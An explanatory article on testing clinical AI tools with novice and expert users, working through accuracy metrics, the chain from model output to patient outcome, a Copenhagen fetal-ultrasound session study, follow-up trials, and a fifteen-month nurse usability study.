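# Testing clinical AI with novice and expert users: live sessions, interviews and the problems they find

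## What accuracy tests measure and what a user session adds

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that turns patient data into something a health worker can use in care, such as a finding, a probability or a suggested diagnosis. Its makers usually judge it by running it on old cases whose answers they know and counting how often it is right. In a user session, a doctor, nurse or student uses the working tool on a case while an observer notes what goes wrong, and an interviewer afterwards asks why. Researchers often recruit both beginners and experienced clinicians, since a tool that suits one group may fail the other. The method comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, and health informatics researchers applied it to electronic records well before the present generation of AI.

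Three kinds of tool serve as examples. An image reader marks findings on a scan or photograph. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, describe a hypothetical one for intensive care that measures on a chest X-ray how far a patient's breathing tube sits from the point where the windpipe divides, and flags the tube as misplaced if the distance is under 10 millimeters. A risk score combines many measurements into one probability. Their example alerts staff when a patient's chance of needing a breathing tube within 48 hours passes 50 percent. A language-model assistant, trained on very large amounts of text, writes a reply when a clinician types a question or pastes in a record.

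### How a retrospective accuracy test works

A retrospective accuracy test runs an AI model on stored cases with known answers and scores its output, with no user involved. The tester collects the cases and fixes a reference answer for each, such as a biopsy result or a reading on which several specialists agreed. For the breathing-tube reader, expert clinicians label each X-ray with the distance in millimeters. The tester runs the model only on cases that the developers did not use to build it, because a model can do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. The tester then compares each output with the reference answer and tallies the results.

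Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 X-rays, and the tube is misplaced in 100 of them. The model flags 90 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 X-rays with a well-placed tube, leaving 855 unflagged. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the model does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 95 percent.

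A nurse at the bedside needs to know how likely a particular flag is to be right, and neither sensitivity nor specificity measures this. In the test set, the model raised 135 flags and 90 were right, or two in three. On a ward where staff misplace only 20 tubes in 1,000, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 18 correct flags and 49 false ones per 1,000 tubes. Despite its excellent test results, only about one flag in four would be right. An accuracy test cannot show whether staff would still read the flags after a month of mostly false alarms.

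The sensitivity and specificity of a risk score depend on where the hospital sets the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients who have the condition but raises more false alarms. Developers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which sums up performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Coiera (2019) points out in *The Last Mile* that a hospital may want to run the model in only one segment of that curve, so a figure for the whole curve can mislead.

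With a language-model assistant, the tester also needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded diagnoses are the same. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) used another language model to grade each diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one. They counted a 4 or 5 as correct, reasoning that the patient's treatment would then stay largely the same. Physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the grading model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

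### Accuracy in late 2026

On tests of this kind, the best systems now beat physicians, often by a wide margin. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2026 together with a paper in *Science*, presented results for the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. Older medical models mostly take in all the facts of a case at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO works toward a diagnosis in steps, choosing what to ask about the history, then which tests to order, and revising its hypotheses after each result. Nori and colleagues' preprint of the study describes a version in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, for instance, and another looks for evidence against the leading one.

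Nori and colleagues built simulated test cases from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system under test starts with a summary of two or three sentences and has to request everything else from a "Gatekeeper", a language model that holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific question or order. If the published case contains no result for a test, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits. In pilot runs it had replied "Not Available", which revealed which lines of inquiry were off track.

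MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Physicians reached it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references and in 22 percent without. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already found that a model from OpenAI did better than physicians, though by a smaller margin. The model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of cases and physicians in 55 percent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The researchers' cases included records of real emergency patients. In one of these, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026),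 the model correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the patient's illness.

The two experiments show whether a model can reason through a hard case, but neither tested a clinician using the tool. Physicians did take part in Microsoft's study. In the preprint, 21 of them typed questions and test orders to the Gatekeeper in a chat window, spending an average of 11.8 minutes per case, but they were competing against the AI. The results therefore leave open how a physician working with MAI-DxO would score. The pair might do better than either alone, or the physician might reject the right answer.

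The accuracy test was also incomplete, because none of the 304 journal patients was healthy or had only a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the system reports disease where there is none. Their figure resembles the sensitivity in the X-ray example, but they had no equivalent of its specificity.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently. The study moves testing into a hospital, but again the physicians will not use the system themselves. Similar limits are common. A table accompanying *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists trials in which language models match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, and most of these trials rely on simulated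 vignettes.

### From output to patient

A correct output helps a patient only if somebody obtains it, sees it, understands it, judges it and acts on it, and any of these steps can fail. To obtain it, someone has to enter the values, type the question or capture a usable image. Nurses in Thai clinics found that an eye-screening AI rejected many of their photographs. The person with the authority to act then has to see the result, which may be in a tab that nobody opens. The reader also has to understand what the result refers to. They could easily mistake "50 percent" on the breathing-tube score for a measure of how ill the patient is now, when it is a forecast for the next two days. Finally, someone has to decide whether the output is right for this patient, and there has to be something useful to do in response.

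Coiera formalized this sequence as information value chain theory. The method, as described in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure*, separates the stages between a user's first interaction with a system and the real-world outcome, and assigns each stage a probability and a value. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, applies the chain to shared electronic records. Clinicians must interact with the system, retrieve information, make a decision and start a process, such as ordering a test, before an outcome can change. The chance of passing from one stage to the next varies with the setting and the system.

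Some invented figures show how much this matters. Take 100 patients whose breathing is about to fail and a risk score with a sensitivity of 90 percent. Say the alert reaches the ward's system in time for 95 percent of the patients it flags. Staff see 80 percent of those alerts, correctly understand 90 percent of the ones they see, accept 80 percent of the ones they understand and act on 90 percent of the ones they accept. The product is

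0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.44,

so 44 of the 100 patients get early treatment. If developers raise the sensitivity to 99 percent and the other rates hold, the number rises to 49. If they leave the model alone and redesign the alert so that staff see 95 percent of them, it rises to 53. An accuracy test can detect the first improvement and is blind to the second.

The calculation above counts only correct alerts. Wrong alerts go through the same steps, and a clinician who rejects one protects the patient. A ward that acted on every alert would look perfect in the calculation but would also treat every false alarm. At the judging step, users need to tell correct alerts from wrong ones, and an observer can study this only by giving them some outputs that are wrong.

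Vinnakota and colleagues use two hypothetical tools to show that even a nearly faultless model can fail to improve care. Clinicians already spot a misplaced breathing tube on an adult's X-ray within minutes, so the image reader tells them nothing new and gives them an extra alert to verify. The first time it is plainly wrong, they have a reason to ignore it. The risk score fails because its alert doesn't change what clinicians do. In their example, the alert arrives for a patient who is recovering well from septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor examines the patient and finds nothing that justifies more breathing support, and the staff already check vital signs every hour, so they do nothing more. Vinnakota and colleagues add that few decision-support systems have improved patient outcomes in randomized trials. They attribute this partly to the choice of problem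 and partly to clinicians' inconsistency in carrying out a treatment once they have decided on it, so better screens alone would not fix it.

User testing is limited for the same reason. Ease of use is an early step towards better clinical outcomes, so a tool that clinicians find pleasant and quick may still not help patients. *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics*, a textbook, warns against expecting benefits at the interaction stage to carry through to clinical outcomes.

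### Usability and the live session

The quality of these early links is usually called usability. The standard ISO 9241-11 defines it as the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach the goal. Efficiency is how much time, effort or other resources they use to do so, and satisfaction is how far the experience of using the tool meets their needs and expectations. Effectiveness therefore depends on both the user and the tool. An image reader with 90 percent sensitivity has low effectiveness if half its users misread the marks it puts on the X-ray.

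A usability problem is a feature of the tool that users misunderstand, or that frustrates them or stops them from completing a task. In the breathing-tube reader, it might be a colored box that marks where the tip of the tube should be but that users take for the tip itself. In a language-model assistant, it might be a reply that has a warning in its last line but is so long that a doctor between patients reads only the first.

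Researchers look for such problems in live sessions, where they observe a person using the working tool on a real, simulated or replayed case. They can see where the user hesitates, what the user overlooks and how the user responds to a wrong output. They then talk with the user to learn why. For example, two doctors may both dismiss a correct alert, one because they never noticed the number it showed and the other because they noticed it and did not believe it. These problems need different fixes, even though the recorded decisions are the same.

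In March 2023, when most developers still treated sensitivity, specificity and AUC as the main measures of a clinical AI, Berkovsky and Coiera (2023) made the case for this kind of study in *Moving beyond algorithmic accuracy to improving user interaction with clinical AI*. They called user interaction a missing link between computational performance and clinical outcomes. The paper is a short opinion piece with no data of its own. Its most practical point is that electronic records already take up much of a clinician's attention, and a badly designed AI tool will take more. Berkovsky and Coiera deliberately treated the AI as a black box and left aside how it might explain its outputs. Explanations are hard to leave out of a live session, because users want to know why the tool flagged a case. Rising accuracy since 2023 has, if anything, strengthened their argument. As models make fewer errors,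 a larger share of the lost benefit comes from the steps after the output.

Testers can bring in users before they have accuracy figures. Coiera argued in 2019 that developers should build and test AI in short cycles in the place where people will use it, as software makers had learned to do. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, covers the same stage. Under its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, researchers should describe the intended users and the tool's planned place in the care pathway. Some of this work can be done before the tool exists. Vinnakota and colleagues suggest giving intended users written cases and asking how uncertain they feel about the decision, then showing them sample outputs to see whether they become less uncertain. If a team had done this for the breathing-tube reader, it could have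 learned before writing any code that its users had no uncertainty to reduce.

Usability is defined for particular users, so findings about a tool's usability apply only to people like those who tested it. A risk score that a senior intensive-care doctor understands immediately may confuse a nurse in the first week on the ward. Inexperience with the medicine also hinders users differently from inexperience with the software.

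## A worked case: students and specialists use a fetal ultrasound AI in Copenhagen

A small Danish study shows how medical inexperience affects the use of an AI tool. In *Deployment of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting*, Wong, Ngo and colleagues (2024) gave an AI tool that reads pregnancy scans to six medical students, an obstetrician and an experienced sonographer (a specialist in performing ultrasound scans), and watched them use it on pregnant volunteers. The main finding concerned something the tool did not do. The team came from the Technical University of Denmark, the University of Copenhagen and hospitals in Copenhagen and Slagelse.

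### Standard planes and how to reach them

Doctors estimate a fetus's weight to check that it is growing normally. As *The performance of sonographic antenatal birth weight assessment assisted with artificial intelligence* (2025) explains, they mainly measure the circumference of the head, the circumference of the abdomen and the length of the thigh bone, or femur, and enter all three into the Hadlock formula. One common version, with lengths in centimeters and weight in grams, is

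log₁₀(weight) = 1.326 − 0.00326 × AC × FL + 0.0107 × HC + 0.0438 × AC + 0.158 × FL,

where HC is head circumference, AC abdominal circumference and FL femur length.

An ultrasound image is a thin slice through the body, and each measurement is valid only on one slice, called the standard plane. Clinicians recognize it by its landmarks, such as the stomach in the abdominal plane. A slanted cut gives a longer outline than a straight one, and the weight formula magnifies the error. For a fetus with a head circumference of 32 centimeters, an abdominal circumference of 31 and a femur length of 6.8, the formula gives about 2,590 grams. If a tilted probe raises the abdominal measurement to 33, the estimate rises 10 percent, to about 2,860 grams.

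Operators recognize a standard plane by checking the image for landmarks. To get that image, they have to slide, turn and tilt a hand-held probe on the mother's abdomen until the slice passes through the right part of the fetus, which may be lying in any position and may move. The screen shows only the current slice, and a beginner can't tell from a wrong slice which way to move the probe. *Determining Fetal Orientations From Blind Sweep Ultrasound Video* (Wiśniewski, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how sonographers build a mental three-dimensional picture of the fetus as they scan and use it to guide the probe. Trainees find it hard to build that picture quickly while also reading the images.

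### The model and the equipment

The tool was a progressive concept bottleneck model. Such a model bases its label on intermediate findings that a person can name, whereas an ordinary image classifier goes straight from image to label. This one first outlines the anatomical structures in the image, then assesses their task-relevant properties, and uses these to classify the image as a standard plane or not. It can therefore show which landmarks are present and which are missing. Wong and colleagues wanted to know whether these explanations helped the people scanning, and whether the tool fitted into a clinic's routine.

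Hospitals often do not let researchers install experimental software on a medical device. The team therefore took only the video that the ultrasound scanner sends out through its HDMI socket, the kind that connects a computer to a screen. The picture traveled as follows:

1. A converter box turned the HDMI signal into a USB signal, so that a computer could read the scanner as if it were a webcam.
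2. A small computer in the room ran the model on the newest video frame. Patient data did not have to leave the room.
3. The same computer put the results on a web page and could record the video for later development.
4. A wireless router sent the page to a tablet next to the scanner.

Each program ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, so a crash in the model would not stop the recording and the system could restart the failed program automatically. This matters in a live session with unfinished research code, because the patient is already on the couch and the session cannot easily be rescheduled.

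The hospital also required equipment that met a safety standard, so the team had to use a compliant mini PC. It ran the model on its ordinary processor and took 1.23 seconds per frame, compared with 0.31 seconds on a workstation and 0.45 seconds on a laptop, both with graphics processors. The team's own software accounted for at most 0.06 seconds of each of these times, so speeding it up would have saved almost no time.

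A 1.2-second delay is harmless for a chest X-ray, but it matters in ultrasound because the probe keeps moving. Each result appears on the tablet 1.2 seconds after the scanner produced the image and stays there until the next one replaces it, by which time it is for an image almost two and a half seconds old. In Wiśniewski and colleagues' later scanning protocol, the operator moves the probe from the pubic bone to the top of the womb in ten seconds. At that pace, the mini PC would process about eight frames. The path is roughly 30 centimeters long in late pregnancy, so the probe would travel nearly 4 centimeters between processed frames. It could cross a standard plane without the model ever receiving the image, and if the tablet did report a standard plane, the probe would already have left it.

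### The sessions

Wong and colleagues recruited two volunteer patients midway through the third trimester. They divided the six students, who were in the later years of a medical degree, into pairs. The first pair saw everything the model produced, including which landmarks were present or missing. The second pair saw only whether the current image was a standard plane, close to one, or unknown. The third pair scanned without the AI. The researchers observed each student during the scan and interviewed them afterwards.

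In separate sessions, the researchers asked the obstetrician and the sonographer to use the tool and comment on how well it performed.

### What the students did

All four students who had the AI called it helpful, and one of the two without it said such help would have been useful. But the four had trouble working out which part of the fetus they were looking at, even when the tablet listed landmarks. They all ended up moving the probe around blindly until the tool signaled a standard plane.

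The tactic did not always work. Sometimes the tablet indicated that a plane was near, but the student did not know which way to move the probe to reach it. Three of the four students asked for help with navigation and said that ideally the tool would tell them the direction to a given plane. The femur was the hardest, because the operator has to capture the bone lengthwise. All four also asked for a higher frame rate so that they could move the probe faster without the tool lagging, but the three who wanted help with navigation acknowledged that this would solve only part of the problem.

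One student in the first pair found it helpful that the explanations showed whether a landmark was visible, and the other was neutral. Two students without explanations, one with the plain label and one with no AI, found it hard to tell what their image still lacked. This suggests that the landmark list meets a real need, but only when the probe is already close to the plane.

Nearly everyone wanted the results on the ultrasound machine instead of a second screen, though most accepted the tablet as good enough for a test. The team had given up that integration to get into the clinic early, so the complaint is about what a finished product needs, not a fault in the model.

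### What the specialists did

The obstetrician could find the planes without help and used the tool to confirm judgments already made. During the scan, the obstetrician saved a screenshot whenever an image looked like a standard plane. After the scan, the obstetrician reviewed the screenshots alongside the model's assessments and explanations and picked the best ones for the report.

The delay that held the students back hardly matters in this way of working, because a saved image does not move. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a slow model could run only when the operator freezes the picture. That design would suit the obstetrician but be nearly useless to a student who is still searching.

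The sonographer described the predictions as generally accurate and the system as potentially valuable for inexperienced users, but relied more on personal judgment than on the tool's feedback. Other work by Danish researchers gives a possible reason. Jakob Ambsdorf, a doctoral student who spent time in the clinic at Rigshospitalet, a Copenhagen hospital, told DTU Compute, the computing department of the Technical University of Denmark, that sonographers wanted help improving their images more than making diagnoses. The project therefore recommends slight changes to the probe's position or the machine's settings, which Ambsdorf compared to lane assistance in a car. Such small corrections probably do little for a user who cannot yet find roughly the right view.

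### Why stored video would have missed it

A retrospective accuracy test on recorded scans would not have shown that the tablet failed to tell students where to move the probe next. In a recording, someone has already steered the probe, so the model's output can't change the next frame. In the clinic, the students moved the probe in response to the tablet, and the missing directions became obvious within one scan.

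Better accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. A model that classified every frame perfectly would still have shown a student "unknown plane" through most of the search, without indicating where the right plane was. Testing on stored frames also hides the delay, because a tester can process them in large batches with nobody waiting for the answer.

Anyone who teaches scanning could have warned the developers that beginners get lost, and recordings of beginners would have shown it too. Martin Tolsgaard, a co-author of the Copenhagen study, had written a thesis on learning ultrasound skills in 2017, which Wiśniewski and colleagues cite for their account of the mental picture that sonographers build. The sessions also showed that feedback on the plane did not stop students getting lost, and how students behaved when that feedback was all they had. Wong and colleagues concluded that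 acquiring the image is the major part of the challenge in ultrasound, whereas researchers in medical image analysis mostly work on interpreting it.

### How much weight the findings bear

Eight people took part, with only two students in each condition. A sample this small can expose a problem but cannot show how many users would encounter it. The navigation finding is still credible because all four students with the AI fell back on blind searching, three asked for directions, and the nature of the task explains why. The finding on explanations is much weaker, since it is based on one student who liked them, one who was neutral, and two who missed having them.

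Wong and colleagues conclude that the model works well as a feedback tool, but they report no scanning times, image quality scores or weight estimates. The students' statements are the only evidence that it helped them. The pair without AI could have served as a comparison, but the results include only one remark from one of these students on each of two interview topics, and nothing specific from the other. The developers ran the sessions themselves, and students may be reluctant to tell a tool's makers that it did not help. The team did not count the usability problems or rate their severity, so a reader cannot tell whether the second screen disturbed the work as much as the slow frame rate.

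The researchers assigned the students to different versions of the display and asked the specialists for a professional verdict on the tool, so some of the difference in behavior between the two groups may come from those instructions. With only two patients, the position of one fetus could also have made the task unusually hard or easy for several participants.

### Attempts to solve the navigation problem

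Wiśniewski and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, took up the problem a year later. They cite the Copenhagen sessions in arguing that plane detectors help only after the operator has reached the plane. Their program identifies how the fetus is lying, so that a display could show this throughout the scan. The operator first makes five upward sweeps over the abdomen without trying to find anything. The head appears early in each sweep if the fetus lies head down and late if it lies head up. The program compares the timing with both patterns and takes a majority vote over the sweeps. To determine which way the fetus faces, it draws an arrow between two structures in the brain, one behind the other.

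The team tried this on 13 women. The program failed to find the fetal head in two of them and correctly identified whether the fetus was head up or head down in the other 11. But ten of those 11 fetuses were head down, so a program that always answered "head down" would have missed only one. The team's program also reported which way the fetus was facing for nine women, all correctly, and gave no answer for the other four. Nobody used the output while scanning, so this was again an accuracy test. Another live session would be needed to find out whether a student could use "head down, facing left" to decide how to move the probe.

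Other developers remove the search for a plane altogether, which also means novices don't learn to find one. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* describes a model that works from blind sweeps alone, even when novices make them. At sites in Chicago and Nairobi, it estimated the age of the fetus with an average error of 4.2 days, against 4.5 days for the standard clinical assessment.

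Developers can leave trained operators to steer the probe themselves. In the randomized trial *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (2025), two sonographers attended each session. One, chosen at random, scanned with an AI that picks out and labels standard planes in the live video and takes the measurements. The other scanned in the usual way. This design measures how much plane detection helps people who already know how to reach the plane.

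### Larger tests of the explanations

Most of the follow-up in Copenhagen has concerned the explanations. For their master's thesis, *Designing Responsible AI Interfaces in Obstetric Ultrasound* (June 2024), von Essen and Pedersen held focus groups and a user-testing workshop with the same research group's prototype. They found that the interface did not serve clinicians' need for certainty and accountability well, and urged the designers to make it easier to interpret instead of paring it down further.

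In *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025) then measured how often clinicians agreed with the explanations and found them useful. They developed a modified version of the same kind of model on 9,352 annotated images and evaluated it on 100 newly collected videos, with clinicians from more than one institution. The model classified 96.3 percent of images correctly and judged the quality of standard planes about as well as clinicians did. Expert clinicians agreed with its outlines of the anatomy in 83.3 percent of cases and with its explanations in 74.2 percent. A panel of clinicians rated the outlines useful in 72.4 percent of cases and the explanations in 75 percent.

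The model identified the plane correctly more often than it gave convincing reasons, and about one in four of its explanations were of no use to the clinicians who read them. An accuracy test would have produced only the 96.3 percent figure. Bashir and colleagues also found a use they had not foreseen. The model's scores reliably separated experienced clinicians from less experienced ones, so a training program might use the model to measure how well someone scans. These results describe the quality of the model's output and what clinicians thought of it, but they do not show whether anyone scans better with the model than without it.

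A randomized trial called SCAN-AID addresses that question for beginners. The Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation registered it on ClinicalTrials.gov in January 2024 as NCT06232187. *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the entry, describes a plan to randomize 75 medical students with no training in fetal or abdominal ultrasound to three groups. One group gets a bare label (standard plane, non-standard plane or off plane), another gets the fuller explanations with the anatomy outlined, and the control group gets a poster of the standard planes.

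The three conditions are almost the same as in the sessions with six students, but each has 25 people instead of two. The trial also fixes some of the earlier weaknesses. One student from each group scans the same pregnant woman, so an awkwardly placed fetus makes scanning harder for all three groups. The main outcome is the percentage difference between the student's weight estimate and that of an expert who scanned the woman within the previous five days. If the expert estimates 3,000 grams and the student 2,700, the difference is 10 percent. According to Syfrah (2024), another site that republishes the entry, a fetal medicine consultant scores the images without knowing which help the student had, and the researchers also measure usability and reaction time.

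The expert's weight estimate is slightly out of date by the time the students scan, because the fetus keeps growing. A fetus in the last weeks of pregnancy gains around 200 grams a week, so a five-day gap could account for an error of about 5 percent. Students who scan the same woman on the same day share this error, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than any single group's accuracy.

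The trial tests how much explanation a beginner should get, and none of its groups gets directions for moving the probe. If the two AI groups do equally well, the explanations may not help, or students may have spent most of the scan too far from any plane for explanations to matter. There is some reason to expect explanations to have only a small effect. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from stored images of the head. Seeing the model's estimate improved theirs, and adding explanations made no further significant difference. Because the clinicians did not have to find the images themselves, the result applies only partly to students performing a scan.

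SCAN-AID was due to finish in September 2024. The research team last updated the registry entry in May 2024, and AI Analytics' *AI Support in Novice's Decision-making for Ultrasound Fetal Weight Estimation* lists the trial's status as unknown. No results appear to have been published by December 2026. The students have probably done their scans, because ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Comparative Study of AI Methods for Fetal Diagnostic Accuracy in Ultrasound*, the entry for a supplementary study comparing two AI methods, refers to their randomization in the past tense.

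The same academy has since registered a trial in which beginners and specialists follow the same procedure. Tundra Space's *Impact of AI Feedback on Ultrasound Biometry Accuracy Across the Expertise Levels* lists 25 novices, 25 intermediates and 25 experts. Half will measure the fetus with live AI feedback and half without. The researchers will compare each weight estimate with the baby's actual birth weight, and will record how long the scan takes and how much mental effort it requires. They want to know whether the AI helps less as experience grows, which the results from the six students, the obstetrician and the sonographer could only suggest. With about a dozen people in each combination of experience and AI support, the trial can detect only large differences. It had not begun recruiting at the end of March 2026, and its planned completion date is March 2027.

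## Who counts as a novice or an expert, and what each group finds

The Copenhagen researchers separated novices from specialists by how much ultrasound they had done. But a person can be experienced in one respect and a beginner in another. *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Health Care* (Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage, 2010) starts from three kinds of experience that the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen distinguished in 1993: knowledge of the domain, which for a clinical tool means the medical task, experience with computers generally, and experience with the system under test.

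A clinical novice has little experience of the medical task and a clinical expert has a lot. A tool novice has little experience of the particular system, whatever their medical experience, and a tool expert has used it extensively. For the breathing-tube reader, the two distinctions give four kinds of participant:

| | Tool novice | Tool expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinical novice** | A medical student trying the reader for the first time | A junior doctor who has used it on every shift for six months |
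| **Clinical expert** | A senior consultant on the first day with it | A senior consultant who has used it for a year |

A consultant on their first day with the software can judge from the X-ray whether the tube is in the right place but may not know what the colored box on the screen means. A junior doctor who already uses the software knows what the box means but may be slower to notice that the box is in the wrong place. If a test report calls both of them "experienced users", readers can't tell which difficulty it is describing.

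Whether a clinician counts as a novice or an expert depends on the exact task. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, graded physicians on their knowledge of radiology. It classed a radiologist as an expert, a lung specialist as competent and an allergist as a novice, although all three were practicing doctors. Experience with software varies in the same way, because record systems have so many functions that daily users remain beginners in the parts they rarely open.

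Clinicians probably differ less in general computer experience than they once did. The nurses Kjeldskov and colleagues tested in 2002 called themselves novices with information technology. In *Comparing Electronic Health Record Usability of Primary Care Physicians by Clinical Year*, by Clarke, Belden and Kim, 28 of 29 American residents (doctors in specialist training) rated themselves skilled or very skilled.

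### Familiarity with AI

Recent studies record a fourth kind of experience, familiarity with AI. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a test of AICare, a system that predicts premature births and deaths among dialysis patients. The researchers asked 16 clinicians in China how long they had practiced, how familiar they were with AI on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often they had used it. Of the five with more than 15 years of experience, four had never used AI. All five with five years or less had used it, four of them frequently or daily. One chief physician with over 20 years of practice gave the top rating for familiarity but had never used AI, so familiarity with AI doesn't always mean having used it.

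Some other studies found more AI experience or familiarity among older or more senior clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 78 clinicians had used AI in patient care and 181 had not. The users were older (median age 38 versus 34) and had practiced longer (a median of seven years versus four), though the difference in years of practice could be due to chance. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations for chest X-ray AI, self-rated familiarity with AI rose slightly with seniority. Test teams therefore need to ask participants about their AI experience instead of inferring it from age or rank.

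Specialists in a field with many AI products may know little about how those products work. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a survey of 26 radiologists and 20 trainees, in which 52 percent of respondents had no significant experience with machine learning. It is not yet known whether familiarity with AI changes which usability problems people meet. Testers can record this familiarity with two questions at the start of a session, so that its effect can be studied later.

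### Seven nurses, fifteen months apart

The effect of tool experience is easier to isolate, because researchers can test the same people before and after they learn a system. Kjeldskov and colleagues did this with an electronic patient record made by IBM at a large regional hospital in Denmark. In May 2002, as the hospital was introducing the system, they brought seven nurses to a usability laboratory at Aalborg University. The nurses had between 2 and 31 years of nursing experience and had received 14 to 30 hours of training on the system. The same seven returned in August 2003, after about 15 months of using it in their daily work, 10 to 20 times a day for a daily total of about two hours.

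Each nurse worked through seven tasks in about 45 minutes, saying aloud what she was thinking. The tasks followed a working day, from finding information about patients and planning the day's work to writing notes and entering measurements such as blood pressure. The nurses did the same tasks in both rounds. If a nurse got stuck, the researcher in the room helped her, and if she still could not finish, she moved on. Two other researchers watched the 14 videos, without being told which year each came from, and listed the usability problems.

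They also rated how badly each problem disturbed each nurse's work, as cosmetic, serious or critical. In the overall count, a problem has the worst rating that any nurse's experience gave it. Subtracting the totals for the two rounds gives this split:

| Severity | Only as tool novices | In both rounds | Only as tool experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 17 | 2 | 27 |
| Serious | 22 | 23 | 11 | 56 |
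| Cosmetic | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| **All** | **40** | **43** | **20** | **103** |
| Met by more than one nurse | 16 | 40 | 5 | 61 |

The nurses encountered 83 of the 103 problems as tool novices, including 25 of the 27 critical ones, and 63 as tool experts, including 19 of the critical ones. Most of the problems they encountered only as novices concerned simple data entry, such as typing in a patient's values. The problems they encountered both times typically concerned more advanced entry or questions that called for judgment. The 20 they encountered only as experts were mainly in functions they had not used as novices, such as lists of work tasks.

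The average nurse encountered 31.4 problems in the first round and 23.9 in the second. Serious problems account for most of the change, falling from 17.3 per nurse to 9.1. Critical problems fell from 5.3 to 3.3 and cosmetic ones rose from 8.9 to 11.4, but with only seven nurses neither change was statistically significant. The paper's conclusion describes both changes as significant, contrary to its own tests. The number of cosmetic problems may have risen because faults that once disrupted the nurses' work had become minor annoyances. The 43 problems found in both rounds fit this explanation. About as many nurses encountered each of them in the second round as in the first, but the average severity fell from 1.91 to 1.55 on a scale where 1 is cosmetic and 3 is critical.

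The nurses fully solved an average of 3.57 of the seven tasks as tool novices and 6.29 as tool experts. Their working time did not differ significantly, either in total or for any single task. Even after 15 months, four of the seven nurses could not fully solve every task.

Kjeldskov and colleagues also gave the nurses a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, right after each session. The average frustration score fell from 295 to 74 and the total workload score from 1,124 to 602. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers had too little time with the nurses in the first round and measured only four of them. But a drop is believable, since most of the nurses questioned in that round were frustrated because they couldn't complete the tasks properly.

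### Whether to test both groups

Kjeldskov and colleagues advise testing with both tool novices and tool experts, because each group gives a different view of the system. Their data support this advice less strongly than the 20 problems found only with experts suggest. Only one nurse met each of 15 of these problems. Of the other five, three were serious and two cosmetic. The second round, with experts, therefore mostly widened the range of problems found and revealed few dangerous ones. It found two new critical problems, each in a single nurse's session.

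A problem that only one nurse met can still be real. If a fault affects one user in ten, a test with seven users will usually reveal it once or not at all. But extra sessions tend to reveal more problems of this kind, whoever takes part. In *Active Involvement of End-Users in an EHR Procurement Process*, clinicians and other staff tried out three record systems that a hospital was considering, and about 60 percent of the problems came from only one participant. Kjeldskov and colleagues did not test a second group of seven tool novices for comparison, so some of the 20 new problems may be due more to the seven extra sessions than to 15 months of experience. The problems in the work task lists are the most likely to result from experience, because the nurses had to learn that those lists existed before they could have trouble with them.

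Testing only in 2003 would have been worse than testing only in 2002, because the team would have missed 40 problems. Sixteen of these had affected more than one nurse, and four of those 16 were critical. A team that can run only one round should therefore recruit tool novices who know the clinical work. Kjeldskov and colleagues make the same point about evaluations for which tool experts are scarce.

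The stronger reason for a second round is to learn which of the first round's problems persist. The nurses got past 40 of their original 83 problems, which is the kind of adjustment managers often hope for when a system is awkward. The other 43 remained, including 17 of the 25 critical ones, though some had become less disruptive. Hospitals also keep hiring, so a problem that disappears for one group of nurses returns with the next. Changing the system, however, disrupts people who have already learned it. Kjeldskov and colleagues warn that a redesign may cause returning users more trouble than it saves them, especially if it only removes cosmetic problems.

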